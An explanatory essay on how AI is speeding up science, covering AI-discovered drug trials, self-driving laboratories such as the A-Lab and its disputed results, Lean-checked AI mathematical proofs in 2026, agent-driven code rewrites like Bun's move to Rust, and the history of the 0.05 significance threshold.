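These calculations show that a small loss of validity could have cancelled a huge gain in speed, but not that it did. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that good tests fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies found effective drugs, the drugs became cheap, and researchers moved on to other diseases. The diseases that remained, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, are those with poor tests. This hypothesis fits the history, including the recent success with genetic diseases, but nobody can measure the decline in validity directly, because that would mean giving patients large numbers of compounds that had failed in the laboratory.

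Companies also have a weak incentive to fix this bottleneck. A company that spends heavily on a better laboratory model of a disease can use it to find a promising target, but its early trials reveal the target to competitors, who can then design their own drugs against it. A new molecule is much easier to protect with a patent. Scannell argues that this leads companies to invest too much in chemistry and too little in finding out whether the resulting molecules will help patients.

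### AI-discovered drugs in trials

AI can now choose a drug target, design a molecule for it or predict how the body will absorb that molecule. Companies call a drug "AI-discovered" if they used AI for any of these steps. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no such drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026.

A drug must normally pass three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III tests it in 300 to 3,000. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues compared AI-discovered drugs with past averages. The AI-discovered drugs succeeded 80–90% of the time in Phase I, well above the usual rate, and about 40% of the time in Phase II, which is about the usual rate.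 The samples were small, with *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reporting 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I and 4 out of 10 in Phase II. A standard 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 runs from 12% to 74%, so AI could have considerably raised or lowered the Phase II success rate without this study detecting it.

If the pattern is real, a natural explanation is that AI has become good at designing molecules that pass Phase I without getting better at choosing their targets. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the idea that acting on the target will help patients, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out.

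Even the Phase I advantage is uncertain. Jayatunga and colleagues used a historical success rate of 40–65%, but the FDA's figure is about 70%, which would make the advantage much smaller. Many of the results came from the companies themselves, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. More recently, the health-data company IQVIA (2026) reported a 75% Phase I success rate over three years for AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies.

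Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug and one of the most advanced candidates, beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to the drug industry. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics-based simulation along with machine learning, so people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug. Zasocitinib is an example of a better molecule rather than a better target, because researchers already knew that drugs against its target worked. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the proxy used to predict whether the drug would work in patients had high validity, which is when better chemistry should help most.

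Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a harder test because AI picked the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase II trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo, according to IntuitionLabs. These results are encouraging, but the patients were split among four groups, so each average comes from roughly twenty people or fewer. A Phase III trial with 320 patients should give a much clearer answer.

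Other candidates have done badly. Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain proved safe but showed little evidence of working (Fortune, 2025). Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Computational design doesn't guarantee safety either. Schrödinger stopped work on a leukaemia drug in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs. Conventional drugs fail in all these ways too, and these cases are too few to show whether AI drugs fail more or less often.

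### A better proxy or only more candidates

AI has clearly made early discovery faster. Insilico took about 18 months to get from searching for a target to a finished molecule, which typically takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation*. But if a drug takes 15 years to develop and discovery accounts for 4.5 of them, making discovery three times faster saves three years. Total development time falls to 12 years, so the whole process is only 1.25 times faster. IQVIA found that development times across the industry had grown longer again, matching the longest of the past decade.

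Fewer failures would be worth much more. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail, and companies pay for those failures out of the few successes. Suppose half of ordinary candidates pass Phase I and 40% of those pass Phase II. Out of 100 candidates, 20 reach Phase III. If AI raises the Phase I rate to 87%, about 35 do. But the company still has to run 2.5 Phase II trials for each drug that passes Phase II, and these trials cost far more than Phase I trials. Raising the Phase II rate to 80% would halve the number of trials per successful drug to 1.25.

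So far there is little sign that screening by machine has sped up drug development. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). The review team explained in the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology publication, that scientists already know of more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. AI can find many more such molecules without adding many marketed drugs.

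The likely reason is that a program trained on data from a laboratory test can become very good at predicting the test's results, but will predict poorly for patients if the test is a poor guide to them. Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on bad biological models "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start with data from people, or that first build realistic tests and then use AI to run more of them. In his model, running many valid tests is the most powerful approach.

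AI may also help by selecting treatments for individual patients. Moderna and Merck use software to choose which mutations in each patient's tumour a personalised cancer vaccine should target, and they announced that the vaccine, given with an existing drug, had met its goals in a Phase III trial. The result is only weak evidence on whether AI can pick better drug candidates, because those are intended for everyone with a disease.

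Clinical trials would take years even if every candidate worked. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with the largest costs, such as negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling their patients. Companies must then follow those patients long enough to see whether the drug helps, which can take years if the disease progresses slowly.

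## Letting machines choose the next experiment

When a drug company screens 100,000 compounds, people draw up the list in advance and a robot works through it. In much of laboratory science, though, the next experiment depends on the last result. A chemist who gets a poor yield at 80 °C has to decide whether to raise the temperature, change the solvent or give up on the reaction. According to *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), machines began making such decisions about reaction conditions in the 1970s and 1980s. They followed a simple geometric rule, dropping the worst of the last few settings tried and testing a new one on the opposite side of the others.

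Researchers now call a laboratory "self-driving" if it runs the whole cycle of choosing and testing by itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this closed loop, which works as follows:

1. A model uses the results so far to predict the outcomes of experiments that nobody has run.
2. A rule picks the experiment that looks most useful.
3. Robots run it.
4. The result updates the model, and the cycle starts again.

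Autofinish chose DNA reads in much the same way, but the laboratory still had to run them. Even in a self-driving laboratory, people set the goal, decide what the machine can vary and choose how to measure success.

### Adam, the robot scientist

Adam was a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them. Biologists believed that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions but didn't know which genes produce the enzymes, the proteins that drive those reactions. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009, *The Automation of Science*) gave Adam the task of finding those genes.

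For each of these "orphan" enzymes, Adam used gene databases to find yeast genes that might produce it. It then used a logical model of yeast's chemistry to predict what should happen if each candidate was the right gene. For example, if a gene produces an enzyme needed to make lysine, which yeast needs to grow, a strain without that gene should be short of lysine. Adding lysine should then help that strain more than it helps normal yeast. To test this, Adam would take the strain from a freezer, grow both kinds of yeast with and without added lysine, and check whether the lysine affected them differently.

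Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. It confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Another six were already well supported in the literature, and Adam tested them only because its database was incomplete. They served as an accidental check on the method, and Adam's results were significant for five of the six. Of the remaining two hypotheses, one had a result that was not significant and the other may have been a mistake.

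Growth curves are indirect evidence, so the researchers also purified the proteins from three of the genes and tested them by hand. All three worked as Adam had predicted, but one was among the six already known, so only two of the 12 new findings had this stronger confirmation.

Adam relied heavily on people. Biologists at the University of Cambridge helped build its model of yeast, which covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. King and colleagues accepted that Adam's knowledge was "of a modest kind", and that a critic might call it implicit in how they had set up the problem. Adam could run for only a few days without help, and they advised keeping a technician nearby.

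Adam could design and start more than a thousand experiments a day, far more than a person could plan one by one. But each took up to five days, because the yeast had to grow.

### Bayesian optimisation

Adam tested hypotheses that were either right or wrong, but most self-driving laboratories look for the settings that give the best result, such as the recipe with the highest yield. Many use Bayesian optimisation. After each experiment, a statistical model gives every untried recipe a predicted result, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is larger for recipes less similar to those already tested.

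The laboratory could always test the recipe with the highest prediction, but it would then keep making small changes to what already works. A popular alternative is expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, b, counting any result below b as zero. If the possible results follow a normal distribution, the formula is

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

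Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which equals the chance of an improvement, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, and the laboratory has to choose between two recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Chance of beating 70% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 72% | 1 point | 98% | 2.0 points |
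| Uncertain | 68% | 10 points | 42% | 3.1 points |

The rule picks the uncertain recipe, even though it will probably fail. A failure uses up one experiment, while a success could raise the yield by ten points or more. If the yield turns out to be 60%, the model predicts lower yields for similar recipes, with less uncertainty, so the rule may well pick the safe recipe next.

### Measuring the acceleration

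Researchers usually measure the benefit with the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the loop needs. If random choice takes 120 experiments to find a recipe with a 90% yield and the loop takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 published values, ranging from 1.3 to 100, and their median is also six. The factor tends to be higher when the laboratory can vary more things at once, because choosing experiments at random works poorly when there are many possible combinations.

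Most of the studies compared the loop with random choice or an evenly spaced grid, neither of which is how an experienced chemist chooses experiments. Only two of the 33 values involve people, and both are 1.3. In one, a simulated search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed 10. The other, from a study of battery electrolytes, compares people with random search rather than with the loop. In that study the loop was six times as efficient as random search, so it would probably have been roughly five to eight times as efficient as people.

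People may do worse when an experiment has more variables. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they could use their knowledge of chemistry, which wasn't built into the optimiser. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best combination, which none of the chemists did.

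The measured speedup also depends on the target. One group looked for the toughest plastic structure by testing 600 designs on a grid, three times each. The loop matched the grid's best design with 18 times fewer experiments. When the researchers used the loop's own best design as the target, the factor rose to 56. Only seven of the 33 values come from running both methods as physical experiments. The rest come from simulations or from replaying old data.

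An acceleration factor also counts experiments rather than days. Suppose each experiment takes a day and the laboratory can run 40 side by side. Random choice then takes three days to complete 120 experiments, while a loop that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment takes 20 days to complete 20. The loop uses less material but takes longer. Choosing experiments in batches avoids most of the delay, although later choices in each batch then benefit less from earlier ones.

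### How the A-Lab works

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Computers can predict far more stable compounds than chemists have time to make, and the A-Lab was meant to close that gap. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab worked through a list of predicted compounds that people had chosen.

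For each target, a program trained on more than 33,000 published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, based on how chemists had made similar compounds. Another program chose the temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground the product for an X-ray measurement, which software interpreted. If less than half of the product was the target compound, the A-Lab tried a different recipe.

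These later choices came from chemical reasoning rather than Bayesian optimisation. Powders usually react two at a time and form intermediate compounds on the way to the target. If an intermediate is already almost as stable as the target, little energy is left to drive the last reaction. In one case the A-Lab found a route whose intermediate left almost ten times as much energy for the final step, and the yield rose by about 70%. The lab also recorded which pairs of compounds had reacted and used this record to skip recipes that would fail in a known way, which cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%.

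The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Szymanski and colleagues originally reported that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. Most of these successes came from the first recipes, which were modeled on published ones. In the corrected results, learning from failed experiments accounts for only 6 of 36 successes.

### The dispute over what it had made

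Soon after the paper appeared in November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that the A-Lab had misread its results. He and the Princeton chemist Leslie Schoop then led a full re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

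The argument depends on how chemists identify a powder. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify it. An analyst calculates the pattern that a proposed structure should give, then adjusts the details of the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. But a mixture of known compounds can produce a similar pattern, so the analyst also has to rule out known explanations.

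Many of the A-Lab's targets were especially hard to tell apart from known materials. For example, one target contained magnesium, nickel and oxygen, with each metal in its own fixed positions. Chemists had long known a material in which the same metals are scattered at random over those positions. The orderly version should produce extra peaks, but the A-Lab's measurement lacked them, so the robot had most likely made the known material.

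Leeman and colleagues found this problem in 24 of the 36 syntheses that they counted as full successes. In 18, the calculated pattern matched the measured one very poorly, and in 8, the analysis had used a different structure from the predicted one. Three materials were correctly identified but already known. Some compounds had more than one problem, and only one of the 36 had none.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a person could interpret the measurements better but said the aim had been to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal. But she said a knowledgeable person was still needed to determine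 what the robots had made.

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title no longer includes the word. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then checked the remaining 40 claimed successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging 4 inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed this analysis. The success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%.

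The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. It also counts a compound as a success if some of its atoms are in random positions, and the critics' main explanation of the results was that the A-Lab had made such disordered compounds. The two sides still disagree about how well the X-ray data identify some of the compounds. The remaining result is that the robot can usually make a requested compound from a recipe it hasn't seen, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than 41 discoveries in 17 days.

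The A-Lab was more successful at automating the choice of experiments than the interpretation of their results. It could make and measure about 21 samples a day, but its software could not reliably determine what was in them, and correcting the published results took more than two years. That delay had more to do with academic publishing than with the time needed to examine 40 samples. Still, a laboratory that produces several hundred samples a month needs much better software or several skilled people to interpret them.

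### Laboratories directed by language models

A Bayesian optimiser has no information about chemistry beyond the numbers it receives. Large language models are also trained on textbooks and papers, and can suggest an ingredient that nobody put on the list. In 2023 a system called Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan chemistry experiments and control the equipment. More recent systems have run much larger projects.

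Smith, Wong and colleagues describe what is probably the largest example in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, which involves mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and dozens of other ingredients. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked that the robots could carry out each design, and GPT-5 used the experimental results to plan the next round.

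Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from GPT-5's choices. After the first round, GPT-5 flagged that identical mixtures were giving very different results, so Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions. They also bought ingredients GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, which Smith and colleagues attribute to all these changes together. Separating their effects would require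 a second campaign on the same robots, with people or an ordinary optimiser choosing the mixtures. OpenAI also notes that the result covers one protein and one production system.

Other researchers use language models to explain why a recipe works as well as to find one. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes SynAgent, a system that grows thin films of a battery material on a heated surface. SynAgent writes down hypotheses and tries to disprove them by testing conditions that it predicts will fail, which an optimiser searching only for the best film is not designed to do. In 18 experiments, it found that crystals start to form abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. The test was small and largely about one variable, but other laboratories can check and reuse the result.

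Language models also make mistakes, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that these matter more when the model controls equipment. A wrong command can break an instrument or create a safety hazard, whereas a false sentence in a report can be corrected.

### Waiting for the experiment

In all these laboratories, the experiment takes hours or days. The A-Lab takes more than two hours to warm its samples to 300 °C, then heats them further and holds them at the final temperature for four hours. The furnace then has to cool. The X-ray scan takes only eight minutes. Choosing recipes faster would hardly change the time between one attempt and the next.

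Rushing the chemistry can also make the results worse. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failures to slow reactions. When they ground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. They also say that holding many of the successful samples at temperature for longer could have made them purer.

More furnaces let a laboratory process more samples a day, and the A-Lab already heats as many as 32 at once in four furnaces. But extra furnaces don't shorten the wait for any one result, so a laboratory that needs ten rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, still has to wait ten times.

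The GPT-5 project took six months, much of it spent on work other than incubation. Each mixture was meant to incubate for 20 hours, so six rounds would need only five days if every plate in a round could incubate together. Some of the remaining time went into running hundreds of plates on shared equipment, obtaining ingredients and fixing the procedure between rounds. Better organisation could shorten that time considerably, and the last three rounds took only two months.

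Generating ideas faster can also lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that if AI makes hypotheses almost effortless to produce, the backlog will move to laboratory testing. Materials science already has such a backlog. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 380,000 stable crystals, according to the Japanese book *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026). At the A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt them all.

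Making a compound is also only an early step towards using it. Engineers still have to find out what it is good for, produce it cheaply and test how long it lasts. New materials have taken an average of 20 years to go from the laboratory to practical use, according to the Institute for Progress's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs*.

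## Checking results by machine

The A-Lab could make samples much faster than its software could reliably identify them. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check many results within hours, so a machine that is usually wrong can still be useful if a quick check finds its mistakes.

Suppose a program solves a problem once in every 100 attempts, and each attempt costs a dollar. With a perfectly accurate check, someone can run the program until an answer passes, at an average cost of $100. But if the check also passes 5% of wrong answers, 100 attempts produce about one right answer and five wrong ones that pass the same check. More attempts don't help, since they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

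### Proofs too long to referee

Traditionally, an expert referee decides whether to accept a proof by reading it and judging whether each line follows. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. No referee could read the proof in full.

To prove that four colours are enough for any map, Appel and Haken considered the smallest map that would need five. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer then showed that if four colours are enough for every smaller map, they are also enough for a map containing that arrangement. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't exist. The computing took about 1,200 hours, and many mathematicians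 were uneasy about accepting a proof they couldn't check by hand.

Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture was harder to check. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right, but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

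Hales had by then started a project to check the whole proof by computer. He and about twenty colleagues finished it in 2014, after eleven years. The check removed the referees' remaining doubt, but preparing the proof for it took much longer than the refereeing had.

### How a proof checker works

The program that most AI mathematics now uses is called Lean. It checks a proof as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem and its definitions in Lean's language, where every symbol has one exact meaning.
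2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually as short commands such as "simplify this expression" or "treat these two cases separately".
3. Lean expands the commands into a long chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows, by a fixed rule of logic, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

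For example, Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself. If a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which fits the definition. A human reader accepts that rearrangement at a glance, but Lean's kernel requires the law of addition that justifies each step. Although this strictness is tedious for people, it is very useful for an AI system because every failed attempt produces an error message that shows where it went wrong.

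The kernel cannot tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, which don't include negatives, so a careless formula may not mean what its author intended. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion at all. People therefore still have to read the formal statement, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

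Checking the translation into Lean is usually much less work than reading the proof. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean versions. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release also lists the axioms each result relies on, so readers can check that a proof doesn't assume what it claims to show.

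### The AI proofs of 2026

Until recently, writing a proof in Lean took so long that few mathematicians did it. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) cites an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page. AI systems didn't help much at first. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in May 2026 Meta released what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, and that they were full of errors. Lean can't detect when definitions and statements don't match the book.

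In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Experts agreed that the work was sound. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to formalise the proof since 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic's researchers said the job now took 30 hours, about a ninth of the time.

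New proofs also became quick to check. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down and give infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Thakker reports that the Lean check took 17 hours, and calculates that formal proof has become roughly 10,000 times faster. The gain is clearly very large, but that figure is shaky because it compares elapsed time for software that can run many copies at once with one person's working hours.

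An OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and finished a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day, according to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026).

Faster checking also helps with proofs that people wrote. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages and was formally verified only in November 2026. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that, according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had fully understood. In doing so, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, which suggests that referees had missed small mistakes but had been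 right about the main result.

Machine checking explains only part of the jump in output, because the models also became much better at finding proofs. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and OpenAI relied on outside mathematicians to check the argument. A few specialists can check one important proof, but not hundreds at a time. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results, about a third of them with formal proofs.

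Without a machine checker, it can be hard to confirm that a result is correct. In February, OpenAI published attempts at a set of research problems called First Proof. Even after feedback from experts, it could say only that at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct.

Finding the proofs can be cheap. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens (units of text) that the model needed to solve the ten problems from the summer would have cost about $2,000. That figure excludes any problems the model failed to solve and the work of preparing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help.

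### Understanding and credit

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly to use the idea elsewhere. A Lean proof is a poor way to find out. Reading Anthropic's 13 million lines at one line a second would take five months without a break. After the Erdős result, the mathematicians who had checked the proof wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and why it mattered. AI can help write such explanations, but readers still need time to absorb them.

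Lean also doesn't check where an idea came from. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that an AI proof didn't credit very similar ideas in the literature. She said this would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew of them.

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a more serious dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem, says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. TNW points out that outsiders cannot verify such assurances. The kernel could check the proof in less than a day, but there is no comparable test for who deserves the credit.

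### Rewriting programs

Few programs come with a formal statement of everything they should do, so programmers rely on tests instead. Each test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A collection of tests, called a test suite, can't prove a program is correct, but a computer can rerun the suite after every change.

Rewriting an old program in a new language suits this kind of check especially well. Engineer's Codex (2026) argues in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that AI agents do well at rewrites because the existing program acts as the specification. When they build a new product, they often have nothing comparable to check their work against.

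The best-documented case is Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig code in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project. Bun's tests, which made more than a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they worked unchanged on the new version.

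About 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the fixes. None of the first draft worked. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Within two days of the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed every test. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

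On that estimate, the rewrite went about 33 times faster. The speedup falls to about eight if measured to 17 June, when Anthropic's coding tool began using the Rust version, 45 days after the work began. Lockwood (2026), a critic of the project, noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun still had no general release on 27 July. Measured to that date, the speedup is at most about four, assuming that a version written by hand would have been ready for release after a year. Bun's bot also had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, nearly twice as many as 18 days earlier. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so it has an interest in favourable numbers, but the code and its history are public.

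The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary value in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The tests missed this because none of them stored enough names to reach the lower limit.

GitHub, a service where programmers share code, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agents in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. The rewrite took 14.5 weeks, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Stephen Toub (2026), the engineer in charge, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents. He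 reported that the AI use cost about $120,000 and that he spent three weeks of his own time on the project. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which would make the project roughly four to seven times faster. Toub's teammates also reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs, but no human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

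Both speedups depend on engineers' guesses about projects that nobody would have started without AI. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. AI, like FORTRAN, therefore made some work worth doing that people would otherwise have skipped.

Agents save less time when they have to change a program's behaviour instead of preserving it. According to a summary on daily.dev, Microsoft tried a coding agent on the core of its .NET software for ten months and accepted 535 of the agent's 878 proposed changes. The agent succeeded most often at removing old code and least often at making code faster. About two-thirds of the lines it added were tests, but when an agent's code does the wrong thing, its tests may check for the same wrong behaviour. People therefore had to review the tests as well as the code, and reviewing became the new bottleneck.

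### The 0.05 threshold

Scientists adopted a mechanical check long before AI. An experiment's p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the observed ones if there is no real effect. In the 1920s the British statistician Ronald Fisher suggested 5% as a convenient limit, and many journals later treated it as a rule. If p was below 0.05, the result was "significant" and the researcher could claim a discovery. Scientists had previously judged evidence by weighing how plausible the idea was and how good the experiment was. The threshold replaced much of this judgment with a comparison anyone could make.

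A 5% threshold does not mean that 95% of significant results are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their experiments have 50% power, meaning that they detect half of the real effects. They find 50 true effects. Of the 900 false hypotheses, 5%, or 45, also pass. Only 50 of the 95 significant results, about 53%, are therefore true. In general, if π is the share of hypotheses that are true, w is the power and α is the threshold, the share of significant results that are true is

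πw / (πw + (1 − π)α)

In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. With the same experiments, this would raise the share of significant results that are true to about 82%, but it would lower power to about 20%, so researchers would find only 20 of the 100 real effects instead of 50. Keeping power at 50% would require larger experiments.

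The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects less to the 5% threshold itself than to its habitual use. His *Mindless Statistics* (2004) describes a "null ritual", in which researchers test the hypothesis of no effect, never specify what their own theory predicts, and use the same threshold whatever the question. His *Statistical Rituals* (2018) reviews surveys of what psychologists think a p-value means. In these surveys, 39% of professors and lecturers and 20% of those who taught statistics wrongly believed that a p-value of 0.01 meant a repeat of the experiment would succeed 99% of the time.

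Attempts to repeat published experiments show how unreliable the check has been. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97 had found statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments in 2016, and 11 (61%) held up. If 53% of significant results were true and each repeat had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, about half the repeats would succeed, which is between the two rates. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second experiment can miss a real effect or differ in an important detail.

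Researchers can also make a false result pass by analysing the data in several ways and reporting the one that passes. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated four common kinds of flexibility, such as choosing between two outcome measures or adding more participants after a disappointing result. Combining all four raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 61%.

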